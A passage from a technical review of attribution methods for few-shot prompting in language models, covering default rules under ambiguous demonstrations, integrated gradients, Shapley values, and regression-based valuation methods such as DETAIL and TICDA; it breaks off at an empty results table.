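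### Preferences that contrary demonstrations do not overturn

Strong defaults also occur in larger models and on natural text. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) looked for them in two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and the further instruction-trained text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every text with label 1 might be a positive film review and every text with label 0 a negative restaurant review. In the test questions, the two features predicted different labels, as in a positive restaurant review.

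They then measured how often the model's answer f(x) agreed with each feature h(x):

h-accuracy = share of test questions x for which f(x) = h(x).

When there are two labels and the two features always disagree on the test questions, the two h-accuracies add up to 100%, and 50% means the model has no overall preference between the features. The table's accuracies for Gemma-2-2B without its decisive demonstration are the same kind of measure. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test questions for each pair of features and averaged over three sets of prompts. They shuffled the demonstrations and corrected for the models' general preference for particular labels, so neither demonstration order nor label preference should account for the results.

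Both models generally classified reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length or final punctuation. On comments that could be sorted by toxicity or by the group they mentioned, neither model clearly used one feature more than the other. On tasks involving pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to rely on the relationship that the dataset was designed to test. Default rules can therefore vary with training as well as with the task. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, but they do not establish the source of these defaults.

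They also tried to change the preferences, partly by replacing eight of the 16 demonstrations with ones that fitted only the intended feature. Eight such demonstrations provide far more evidence than the single decisive one in Ye and colleagues' prompts. Averaged over tasks, the replacements raised text-davinci-002's agreement with the less standard feature from 30.5% to 51.6%, so the model still followed the other feature almost half the time.

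The average hides large differences between features. The table shows text-davinci-002's agreement with the intended feature on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The competing feature was whether the second sentence follows from the first. The final column is the baseline plus the change that Si and colleagues report.

| Intended feature | All 16 ambiguous (%) | Change with 8 decisive (points) | With 8 decisive (%) |
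|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or telephone conversation | 39.5 | +45.9 | 85.4 |
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | +37.3 | 66.0 |
| Shared words | 39.2 | +12.7 | 51.9 |
| Length | 27.3 | +12.8 | 40.1 |
| Negation | 34.7 | +0.7 | 35.4 |

For negation, eight demonstrations that ruled out the default had almost no effect. Removing one of them would presumably also leave most answers unchanged, because the model mostly followed the default anyway, not because the default happened to be right. Even replacing a demonstration might then have little effect.

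Changing the prompt's wording sometimes worked better than using decisive demonstrations. For text-davinci-002, decisive demonstrations raised average agreement with the less standard feature by 21.1 points, while an instruction raised it by 24.2, meaningful label words by 24.4, and a short explanation added to each demonstration by 33.8.

Fine-tuning and the filter for correct answers largely keep such cases out of Ye and colleagues' test. In ordinary use, a low erasure score can mean either that the model's default matched a demonstration or that it overrode one. Users can tell these cases apart by checking whether the answer is correct, but only if they already know the correct rule.

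### When the model already has the information

A default rule is a preference for one way of generalising, but a model may also already know a fact that its prompt contains. Removing that fact from the prompt may then leave the answer unchanged. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of software documentation stating that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. The passage supports a correct answer about the command, but a model that learned the same fact in training can answer without the passage. The passage may therefore receive a score near zero and look irrelevant.

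To control what a model knew, Trinh and colleagues compared a base model with a copy fine-tuned on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages in random order, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from other texts. The study covered three models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters and four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. The passages are reference material rather than solved examples, so the study tests the same weakness in a different kind of prompt.

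Each method's ranking of the passages changed after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random rankings of six passages would have an agreement of about 0.3, so the least consistent methods were barely above chance. Scores from the three methods that rely on the response's probability also tended to fall after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley, which compares internal states, changed only slightly.

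Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could be used to detect when a passage's information was also in the model's weights. They adapted each method to label a relevant passage as already learned when it had little effect on the response. At best, 52% of the labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this, so the rules for turning scores into labels may explain part of the failure. The correct label was also based on where a passage came from, not on whether the model answered from memory.

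How much the change in rankings matters depends on what an attribution should measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank even if the model has since learned the same information. On a stricter view of faithfulness, the ranking should change if the fine-tuned model no longer uses the passage. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, so a comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated texts would help isolate the effect of the overlap.

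Another result shows that other parts of the prompt can take over for what has been removed. Trinh and colleagues measured how much of the context's benefit the highest-scoring passages provided by themselves and how much was lost without them. Writing A for the model's accuracy under each condition, the two measures are

- **Sufficiency:** (A with only the top passages − A with no passages) / (A with all passages − A with no passages)
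- **Necessity:** (A with all passages − A without the top passages) / (A with all passages − A with no passages)

For the base version of Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of only 0.44. They provided the whole benefit alone, yet leaving them out removed less than half of it, presumably because the remaining passages contained some of the same information. Shapley values can give credit to such substitutes.

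All four methods rely in some way on taking text out of the prompt, but they cannot remove information from the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues identify this as the methods' shared weakness. A common test of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring parts of an input, has the same weakness. A method can therefore give a low score to a passage whose content the model already knows without being penalized in the evaluation.

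## Are integrated gradients unsuited to few-shot prompts?

Integrated gradients were the least accurate gradient method in all six tasks that Ye and colleagues built. Datta, Wang and colleagues defend the method for the same use in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. They report that it reliably captures how individual demonstrations influence a model's predictions. Later demonstrations generally received higher scores, which they say agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

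Their abstract does not name the tasks or models, define its measure of faithfulness, or give any figures. It shows that the two teams disagree, but not by how much or about which kinds of prompts.

### Completeness and saturation

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the real prompt. Part of its appeal is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the answer's probability from the baseline to the prompt. A demonstration with a score of 0.30 therefore accounts for a definite share of that change, while a gradient norm of 0.30 can't be interpreted this way.

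Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how the method divides it among the demonstrations. If the total is 0.96, two demonstrations could score 0.80 and 0.16 or the other way round, so completeness does not guarantee that the right demonstration ranks first. The wider theoretical case is also in dispute, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* challenges the claim that only integrated gradients and similar methods satisfy a set of desirable axioms.

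Integrated gradients should also cope better with saturation, where a confident model's probability hardly responds to small changes. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, chose the method partly for this reason. To see how it works, let q be the answer's probability at a point on the line, and let z = log(q / (1 − q)) be the log odds of that answer against all other outputs. With a baseline of zeros, a token's score is

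S(xⱼ) = xⱼ · ∫₀¹ q(1 − q) ∇ₓⱼ z dα.

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but about 0.01 when q is 0.99. A point where the model's prediction is evenly split therefore counts about 25 times as much as one where it is almost certain. This helps only if the uncertainty is about the right thing, such as which of two rules applies.

For ranking demonstrations, the benefit may be small anyway, since saturation alone does not change the order in which the gradient norm ranks them.

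### Does a shrunken prompt still present the same task?

Ye and colleagues suspect that the path is the problem. They suggest that the line from zero to a single word such as "excellent" might pass through something like "okay", "decent" and "good", so the points along it would still concern quality. A few-shot prompt has no obvious equivalent, and a partly formed prompt may no longer define the same task as the full one.

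An idealised model helps to show what the method needs. Suppose each demonstration has a strength between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). Let d be the strength of the decisive demonstration and a₁, …, a₉ the strengths of nine ambiguous ones. The model's confidence in the right rule is

F = d × [1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a₉)],

which is 1 when every demonstration is fully present and 0 if the decisive one is missing. Integrated gradients raise all ten strengths together from 0 to 1, which gives

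- **Decisive demonstration:** ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − α)⁹] dα = 9/10
- **Each ambiguous demonstration:** ∫₀¹ α(1 − α)⁸ dα = 1/90

These are exactly the Shapley values for such a prompt, so the method would pick the right demonstration every time. Integrated gradients can therefore compare demonstrations in principle. But this result depends on F, which treats a demonstration at half strength as having an even chance of being present. A real network receives embeddings at half their normal length, and it isn't guaranteed to respond as F does.

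The same doubt applies to single sentences. Halving the embedding of "excellent" leaves its direction unchanged, and the embedding of "good" need not lie in that direction. In "The film was excellent", the embeddings of the other three words shrink too, so the halfway point is not a sentence of milder praise. The problem may be worse for few-shot prompts, though only in degree, because the answer depends on comparing several lines whose embeddings all shrink together.

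The design of the tested models complicates the objection further. Gemma-2, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B all rescale each token's vector before the first attention layer. Leaving out some learned weights, they compute

N(x) = x / √(m + ε),

where m is the mean of the squared numbers in x and ε is a tiny constant. Unless α is very small, N(αx) is almost equal to N(x). The first attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input at α = 0.5 as at α = 1. The prompt does change for later layers, because the network also adds the shortened embedding to the first layer's output. Still, a half-length prompt may be less garbled than Ye and colleagues fear.

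This rescaling can also cause input × gradient and integrated gradients to miss influence that the gradient norm captures. If lengthening or shortening an embedding does not change N(x), the gradient that flows back through N is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so their dot product, which both methods use, is close to zero. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients can recover the missed influence only very near the baseline, where there may be few or no evenly spaced sample points. Adding up the scores would reveal this error, because the total would not match the change in probability. Ye and colleagues kept the default settings of Captum, an attribution library, and do not report this check.

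### Zeros, padding and other baselines

Ye and colleagues tested whether a different baseline would help. Earlier work on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, had found that its mask token made a better baseline than either zeros or padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Zeros and padding performed about equally. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, so Ye and colleagues tried padding. On Gemma-2-2B, zeros consistently gave higher accuracy than padding.

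This makes the rescaling problem less likely to be the main cause. An embedding generally changes direction as well as length between padding and a real word, so its influence should not vanish from the dot product in the same way, yet accuracy still fell. The comparison does not resolve the path objection, though, because a prompt halfway between padding and text is no more natural than one whose embeddings are scaled to half their length.

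Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course material on attribution, notes that zero embeddings are a common baseline but may not mean anything to the model. For few-shot prompts, both of the tested baselines also erase the target question. A researcher could instead leave the question intact and blank only the demonstrations. The demonstrations' scores would then add up to the difference in the answer's probability with and without them, and the question would score zero.

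A baseline can also make the test trivial. Suppose the baseline is the same prompt with the decisive demonstration's output changed to fit the competing rule. Every other token is identical in the two prompts and scores zero, so the decisive demonstration always ranks first. The result would then only reflect the researcher's choice of which demonstration to change.

### The missing foil

Ye and colleagues also compared the methods unevenly, scoring the answer against a foil for erasure, the gradient norm and input × gradient, but not for integrated gradients. The foil often makes little difference at the real prompt, because the answer and the foil share nearly all the probability. It can matter more near an empty baseline, where most of the probability may go to unrelated words.

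In an invented example, a model gives True and False a probability of zero each at the baseline. Halfway between the baseline and the real prompt, it follows the answer format and gives each 0.50. At the real prompt, it gives True 0.98 and False 0.02.

| Part of the path | Change in True | Change in True minus False |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second half | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.96 |

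More than half of the ordinary total comes from learning the format, which any demonstration can teach. Sharing this credit equally among the demonstrations would leave their ranking unchanged, but if longer or later ones received more of it, they could outrank the decisive demonstration. Subtracting the foil removes the format's contribution from the total, although individual tokens can still receive scores that cancel out.

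Nguyen and colleagues show that integrated gradients can easily be made contrastive by applying the method to the difference between the log probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response. However, the lack of a foil is unlikely to fully explain the method's poor results, because it also came last among the gradient methods in ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL, which has no competing rule to exclude.

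### Results from reasoning steps and steering

Two studies of other problems suggest that integrated gradients are not generally worse than simpler gradient methods. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps a model needs in its written solution to a mathematics problem. They ranked the steps by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each influenced later ones, then removed low-ranked steps one at a time. They kept a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained sufficiently probable. A better ranking should leave fewer steps.

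On the MATH-500 problems, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 27.8% of the steps with plain gradients, 29.2% with input × gradient and 26.1% with integrated gradients. The study describes the three methods as similar across its five models and favors plain gradients because they require much less computation. It ran integrated gradients with only five points along the path and used the average of all tokens in the written solution as the baseline.

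This test had little room to show a large difference. Removing steps in random order left 30.0%, less than four points above the best gradient method, because the check after each removal keeps necessary steps even when the ranking is poor. The averages are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 1.3 points if the reported spread of about 14 points is a standard deviation across the 121 problems that remained after filtering.

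Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer advantage. They steered a model, which means changing its internal states while it generates text so that it favours a certain kind of answer. They scored the tokens in each of 50 examples and selected the three with the most positive scores and the three with the most negative. They then replaced these tokens with a baseline, measured how the internal states changed, and combined the differences into a steering direction. The table gives the resulting accuracy of a Llama model, in per cent, on three multiple-choice tests for each way of selecting the tokens.

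| Test | No steering | Random tokens | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.15 | 38.47 | 41.68 | 45.06 | 47.37 |
| Toxigen | 48.10 | 52.66 | 55.28 | 58.32 | 60.94 |
| FaithEval | 68.00 | 67.29 | 69.12 | 71.13 | 70.94 |
| Average | 50.08 | 52.81 | 55.36 | 58.17 | 59.75 |

Integrated gradients led on truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and toxicity (Toxigen). SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was slightly ahead on FaithEval, which tests whether a model stays faithful to a given text. Nguyen and colleagues also removed the selected tokens directly from TruthfulQA inputs. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the models' preference for the desired response, and removing those with the most positive scores weakened it, so the signs of the scores were informative.

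Better steering is only indirect evidence of a better attribution, since even random tokens improved average accuracy by 2.7 points. The procedure also needs tokens with negative scores. A norm is never negative, so the plain gradient in this comparison was presumably not the gradient norm that did well for Ye and colleagues. The result fits earlier work, cited in *ICE* (2026), which found that the faithfulness of an explanation depends on its type, the model and the task.

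### Which experiment would settle the disagreement?

Part of the conflict may come from how the papers measure success. Ye and colleagues looked only at the rank of the decisive demonstration. Datta and colleagues speak of capturing the influence of individual demonstrations, which could mean agreement across the whole prompt. Suppose removing each of four demonstrations lowers an answer's probability by 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.28, and integrated gradients give them scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.36. The correlation is 0.99, but integrated gradients rank the fourth demonstration first, when the third has the largest effect.

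Position could cause this kind of error. If a model relies more on later demonstrations, higher scores for them are faithful, but a small extra bias in the method could still push an ambiguous demonstration ahead of the decisive one. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution scores systematically favour certain positions and words. In its opening illustration, integrated gradients were more even across positions than plain gradients but favoured full stops over commas. The higher scores that Datta and colleagues report for later demonstrations could therefore come from the model, the method or both.

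The prompts that Ye and colleagues wrote allow a direct test of the path objection. Each prompt has a counterpart that differs only in the decisive demonstration's output and has a different answer. A researcher could shorten the embeddings of both prompts by the same factor and check whether the model still answers them differently. If it does so along most of the path, the shortened prompts still convey the rule and the objection fails. If the answers differ only close to full length, the objection is probably right. The test takes little compute because it needs no gradients.

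The next step would be to run integrated gradients on the same prompts with and without a foil, blanking either the whole prompt or only the demonstrations. Each run should use enough points for the scores to add up as completeness requires. It would be practical to start with small models such as Gemma-2-2B, since memory demands led *ICE* to leave out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion or more parameters.

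For each version, the researcher would record attribution accuracy at every position and the correlation between the scores and the effect of changing each demonstration's output. If adding the foil or keeping the question intact improved the results a lot, the set-up that Ye and colleagues used would explain the poor results. If the correlation were high but accuracy stayed low, the two teams could both be right about what they measured. If both stayed low, the remaining possibility would be that the method works only for certain prompts. Datta and colleagues say their results indicate which prompt formats suit the method best, so running the same comparison on their prompts would test that too.

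## Can demonstrations be valued in the way training data are?

Integrated gradients and the other methods discussed so far explain one answer to one prompt. Users often need to decide which examples to put in their prompts. To help them choose, researchers have borrowed methods for valuing the training data of ordinary classifiers. These methods estimate how much each example helps over many test questions.

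A demonstration can help a model answer one question without being useful on average. Suppose it raises the probability of the right answer by 0.40 for one question and lowers it by 0.05 for each of nine others. Its average effect is (0.40 − 9 × 0.05) / 10 = −0.005, so someone writing a general-purpose prompt should leave it out, even though it may be the best explanation of the one answer it helped.

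### Average effects over many prompts

Valuing a training example usually means retraining the model on many subsets of the data. With demonstrations, a new prompt takes the place of retraining. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, drew M random sets of demonstrations from a pool, used each set as a prompt and measured the model's accuracy on a validation set. The in-context influence of demonstration j is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it, minus the average accuracy of the prompts that don't:

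I(j) = (1 / Nⱼ) Σ f(S), over sets S with j, − (1 / (M − Nⱼ)) Σ f(S), over sets S without j.

Here f(S) is the accuracy with set S as the prompt, and Nⱼ is the number of sets that contain j.

The pool contained 400 examples for each of nine tasks. The prompts were as long as the models' context windows allowed, with 10 to 52 demonstrations depending on the task. Nguyen and Wong then built new prompts from the examples with the highest or lowest influence and tested them on fresh questions. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, LLaMA-13B answered 42.7% of questions correctly with the highest-influence examples, 35.7% with random ones and 22.9% with the lowest-influence ones.

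Most differences were much smaller. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the median gap between prompts drawn from the top fifth of the pool and prompts drawn from the bottom fifth was about 2 percentage points. The largest gap was 16.3 points, again for LLaMA-13B on OpenBookQA. In six combinations the bottom fifth did better, by up to 8.4 points.

An example's influence also depended on the model. On each task, at most four examples were among the most helpful or most harmful for all seven models. On one task where the researchers checked, an example's influence did not correlate with its length, its similarity to the test inputs or how predictable its text was to the model.

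Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, independently developed nearly the same score. Their CondAcc is simply the average accuracy of the prompts that contain a given example. It ranks examples exactly as in-context influence does. To see why, let c be an example's CondAcc, t the average accuracy without it, and A the average over all prompts. If each prompt contains K of the N examples in the pool, then

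A = (K / N)c + (1 − K / N)t, and therefore c − t = (N / (N − K))(c − A).

Since N, K and A are the same for every example, a higher c always means a higher influence.

Their second method, which they call datamodels, fits a linear model to each validation question. It predicts the model's margin, which is the logit of the right label minus the highest logit of a wrong one:

margin ≈ b + w(z₁, 1) + w(z₂, 2) + … + w(z_K, K),

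where w(z, j) is the effect of having example z in position j. An example's overall score is the number of positive weights it receives across all questions and positions.

Chang and Jia tested both methods on five classification tasks with GPT-J and OPT-13B, using three or four demonstrations per prompt. They selected the 20 best examples from a pool of about 1,000 and drew random prompts from those 20. Average accuracy was higher than when drawing from the whole pool, by 7.7 percentage points with CondAcc and 6.3 with datamodels. Collecting the data for the scores took 40,000 to 100,000 prompts per set-up, and the most compute-intensive set-up took more than 500 GPU hours.

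The linear models were also accurate on new combinations of examples, where their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the real margins. However, the fit allows for some interaction between demonstrations, because the researchers adjusted the weights separately for each pattern of labels in the prompt, such as three positive labels followed by a negative one. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that demonstrations contribute more or less independently. These were also ordinary tasks, where no example depended on another to reveal the rule.

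An example can have a high value even if its label is wrong. In another test, Chang and Jia paired every input with every possible label and used CondAcc to select examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about half of the 20 selected examples had the wrong label. Correcting those labels lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points for GPT-J and 0.4 for OPT-13B.

### Linear fits and Shapley values for a single answer

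Comparing prompts with and without a demonstration can also explain a single answer. The researcher keeps the target question fixed and measures the probability of the answer the model gave, not its accuracy over a validation set. ContextCite, one of the methods that Trinh and colleagues tested on passages, takes this approach. It removes random parts of the context, recalculates the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear function to the results:

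f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights are the attribution scores. The fit is sparse, which means that it favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

A Shapley value averages a demonstration's contribution over every order in which the demonstrations could be added. For n demonstrations, let v(S) be the model's success with only the subset S in the prompt. The Shapley value of demonstration i is

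φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all subsets S without i.

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. The values of all demonstrations add up to the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty one.

Suppose a prompt has one decisive demonstration and nine ambiguous ones, and success requires the decisive one plus any other. As in the earlier calculation, the decisive demonstration has a value of 9/10 and each ambiguous one has a value of 1/90.

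Suppose instead that the model's default rule is right, so any one demonstration shows the format and is enough to produce the right answer. Whichever demonstration comes first gets the credit, and each has a value of 1/10. The table compares these values with two alternatives. The linear fit in the table uses prompts that include each demonstration with probability one half, and it has no penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

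| Method | Decisive one and any other needed: decisive | Decisive one and any other needed: each ambiguous | Any one is enough: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Shapley value | 0.900 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

When any single demonstration is enough, removing one at a time gives every demonstration a score of zero, even though the model needs one of them. The linear fit also gives scores close to zero, because a typical trial keeps about half of the demonstrations and so almost always includes one that suffices. Shapley values correctly divide the credit among the demonstrations.

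None of the three methods singles out the decisive demonstration in the last column, and none should, because the model's output depended on it no more than on any other demonstration. If the default is right in half of the prompts, picking the demonstration with the highest Shapley value and breaking ties at random would find the decisive one in 55% of prompts, the same rate predicted earlier for erasure.

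Calculating exact Shapley values requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of n demonstrations, which is 1,024 subsets for ten demonstrations and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. DemoShapley, a method by Xie and colleagues, can approximate the values by sampling. It adds the demonstrations one at a time in a random order, records how much each addition changes performance, and averages over several orders. With ten demonstrations, eight orders take about 80 evaluations.

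### Making removal cheaper

Even removing one part of the prompt at a time takes n evaluations for n parts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate all n effects with fewer evaluations.

They give each part of the context a dial wᵢ between 0 (present) and 1 (removed), which gradually reduces the attention that the model can pay to it. Fully turned, the dial has the same effect as the attention blocking that Ye and colleagues used. If φ(w) is the log probability of the response, the effect of removing only part i is a series,

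φ(eᵢ) − φ(0) = Aᵢ + Bᵢᵢ + higher-order terms,

where eᵢ means that dial i is at 1 and the rest are at 0. Aᵢ is the gradient at the full prompt, and one backward pass gives it for every part. On its own, it would be a straight-line estimate, which fails when the probability has levelled off. The second term corrects for curvature, but B is an n × n matrix and too expensive to compute in full.

Only the diagonal of B matters here, and random numbers can be used to estimate it. Let g be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The i-th entry of the product Bg is Bᵢ₁g₁ + Bᵢ₂g₂ + … + Bᵢₙgₙ. Multiplying this entry by gᵢ gives a value that averages to Bᵢᵢ, because gᵢ² averages 1 and every term except Bᵢᵢgᵢ² averages to zero. A single random list gives a noisy estimate of Bᵢᵢ for every part at once, and averaging over several lists reduces the noise. Liaw and colleagues extend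 this method to the higher-order terms, and they use exact measurements for the few parts whose estimates would be too noisy.

The number of evaluations needed for an error of size ε is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε and does not depend on the number of parts. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it includes derivatives. The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition that the researchers call stability.

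Their experiment is a proof of concept. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a question about one of twelve short passages, and the terms did shrink over the four orders they measured. They computed the effect of the relevant passage exactly and used random lists only for the other eleven. They note that removing each passage in turn may be faster with so few. The method could help more with prompts that have hundreds of demonstrations, but a faster estimate of the same effect will still be close to zero whenever the default rule gives the right answer.

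### Treating the model as a regression

*DETAIL* (Zhou et al., 2024) values demonstrations without removing any from the prompt. It assumes that a language model given demonstrations behaves as if it were fitting a small regression model to them during the forward pass. Influence functions, a standard tool for analyzing training data, can then estimate each demonstration's effect on that regression.

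1. **Representations.** For each demonstration i, take the model's internal state mᵢ in a middle layer, at the last token before the label. This is a list of several thousand numbers. Let yᵢ be the label in numerical form.

2. **Regression.** Find the weights β that best predict the labels from the representations, by minimising Σ(mᵢ·β − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖². The second term penalises large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. Without it, thousands of weights could fit twenty demonstrations perfectly in endlessly many ways. The solution is β = (K + λI)⁻¹ Σ mᵢyᵢ, where K = Σ mᵢmᵢᵀ.

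3. **A small change in weight.** Let demonstration i count slightly more, with weight 1 + ε instead of 1. Its loss has gradient gᵢ, so the minimum is no longer at β. To a first approximation, β moves by −εH⁻¹gᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

4. **Effect on the question.** If the loss on the target question q has gradient g_q, it changes by −ε g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. Dropping −ε leaves a score that is positive when the demonstration helps.

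With constant factors removed, the gradient is gᵢ = mᵢrᵢ + λβ, where rᵢ = mᵢ·β − yᵢ is the regression's error on demonstration i. The score is therefore

I(i, q) = (m_q r_q + λβ)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ (mᵢ rᵢ + λβ).

A demonstration's self-influence is its influence when it is also used as the question, and it tends to be high if the other demonstrations don't support its label. The calculation needs only one forward pass and some linear algebra. Zhou and colleagues save time by using a random projection to compress each representation to about 1,000 numbers.

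Computing the score also requires the correct answer to the target question, because r_q includes it. The score measures whether a demonstration helps move the regression towards that answer. To explain a model's mistake, a researcher would have to use the model's own answer in r_q instead.

A later method, described by Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, leaves the penalty out of the individual losses. This removes the λβ terms and gives a simpler formula:

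s(i, q) = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) × (r_q rᵢ), with H = K + λI.

The first factor measures how closely the two representations are related, and the second whether the regression errs in the same direction on both.

### The regression on an ambiguous prompt

To apply this formula to the VERB-OBJECT task, suppose each representation has two numbers. The first is 1 for "like" and −1 for "love", and the second is 1 for a city and −1 for an animal. The label is 1 for True and −1 for False. The prompt has nine ambiguous demonstrations and one decisive demonstration, "like cats → True", and the target question is "love Rome". With λ = 1, the weights are 0.81 for the verb and 0.14 for the object.

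| Line | Representation | Label | Prediction | Score for the question | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| like Paris (ambiguous) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| love dogs (ambiguous) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| like cats (decisive) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| love Rome (target) | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.67 | – | – |

The decisive demonstration receives all the credit. It would receive the same score if the correct rule were the one about cities, because the regression is not biased toward either feature. A language model with a strong default is. The regression would give credit to the decisive demonstration in every prompt, even when the language model would have answered correctly without it. Although the scores correctly describe the evidence, they describe the language model only if it works like this regression.

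With the λβ terms included, the decisive demonstration leads by only 0.024 to 0.021, and its self-influence is the lowest of the ten instead of the highest. This example shows that two versions of the same idea can rank demonstrations in opposite ways. It doesn't predict how either method would perform on a language model, because real representations have far more dimensions.

### Tests of DETAIL

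Zhou and colleagues tested the method mainly on Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b with four text classification datasets. They replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, so the models had to learn each letter's meaning from the demonstrations.

Removing high-scoring demonstrations hurt accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, Llama-2-7b's accuracy was 14.5% without the ten highest-scoring of twenty demonstrations, 36.0% without ten random ones, and 52.5% without the ten lowest-scoring.

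To test whether self-influence can detect bad labels, four of twenty demonstrations were mislabelled and all twenty were ranked by self-influence. Checking them in that order found the bad labels much faster than checking them at random. Removing one demonstration at a time did hardly better than chance and took about ten times as long. Its poor accuracy is unsurprising if the demonstrations can largely replace one another.

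Self-influence also helped with ordering the demonstrations, raising accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The researchers first observed where in the prompt a mislabelled demonstration did the least harm, then arranged the demonstrations accordingly. They used a different arrangement for one of the three datasets, so the gain partly reflects knowledge of how position affects the model on each task.

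To test selection, they scored twenty demonstrations on a set of validation questions, removed ten of the demonstrations and measured accuracy on 120 other questions. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7b in per cent, with standard errors of about one to three points. For the second column, they averaged the model's representations with those of BERT, a separate text encoder.

| Dataset | DETAIL | DETAIL with BERT | Integrated gradients | Random removal |
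|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 74.7 | 75.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5 | 57.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 |
| AG News | 41.2 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 37.9 |

Integrated gradients, with token scores summed as in Ye and colleagues' tests, did no better than random removal. It took about 8 to 20 minutes per prompt, while DETAIL took 5 to 10 seconds.

### Does the model really fit a regression?

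The assumption behind DETAIL comes from proofs that a simplified transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent on a regression problem within its layers. These proofs do not show that a language model trained on ordinary text has such weights, or uses them when classifying film reviews.

The experiments support the assumption indirectly, since scores derived from it predict which demonstrations matter. However, the scores might work simply because the model's internal states describe the texts well and regression is good at finding examples that agree with one another, whatever the model does with them. The BERT results fit this explanation. Replacing half of each representation with one from BERT improved three of the four averages, although the differences are within the margin of error. If the scores worked by reconstructing the model's own computation, mixing in another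 network should generally have made them worse. But BERT's representations alone did worse than the model's own on every dataset, so the internal states do contain something useful.

Zhou and colleagues found that selecting demonstrations helped Llama-2-13b more clearly than Vicuna-7b, and attributed the difference to the larger model's better internal optimiser. Better representations in the larger model could also explain it.

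Comparing the regression with the model would be a more direct test. If the model fits such a regression, the two should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and should respond the same way when a demonstration's label changes. When the prompt lacks the decisive demonstration, the regression should also reproduce the model's default rule.

Another limitation of DETAIL is that it keeps all representations fixed, so its score leaves out any effect a demonstration has on the answer by changing how the model represents later demonstrations. The model's representation of the fifth demonstration, for example, already contains information from the first four. This omission could be serious in prompts where the rule is clear only from comparing demonstrations.

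### The same idea in tabular models

TICDA applies the regression to tabular foundation models rather than language models. A tabular model receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. As in few-shot prompting, its weights do not change, so each labelled row is a demonstration.

Benihaddadene and colleagues used 38 datasets with up to 4,096 rows each and compared the scores with the effect of removing each row. They also mislabelled 20% of the rows and measured how well each method detected them by AUC, the probability that a mislabelled row ranks above a correctly labelled one (0.5 is chance). The DemoShapley figures come from an approximation with eight random orders.

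| Measure | Model | Removing one row at a time | DemoShapley | Integrated gradients | DETAIL | TICDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
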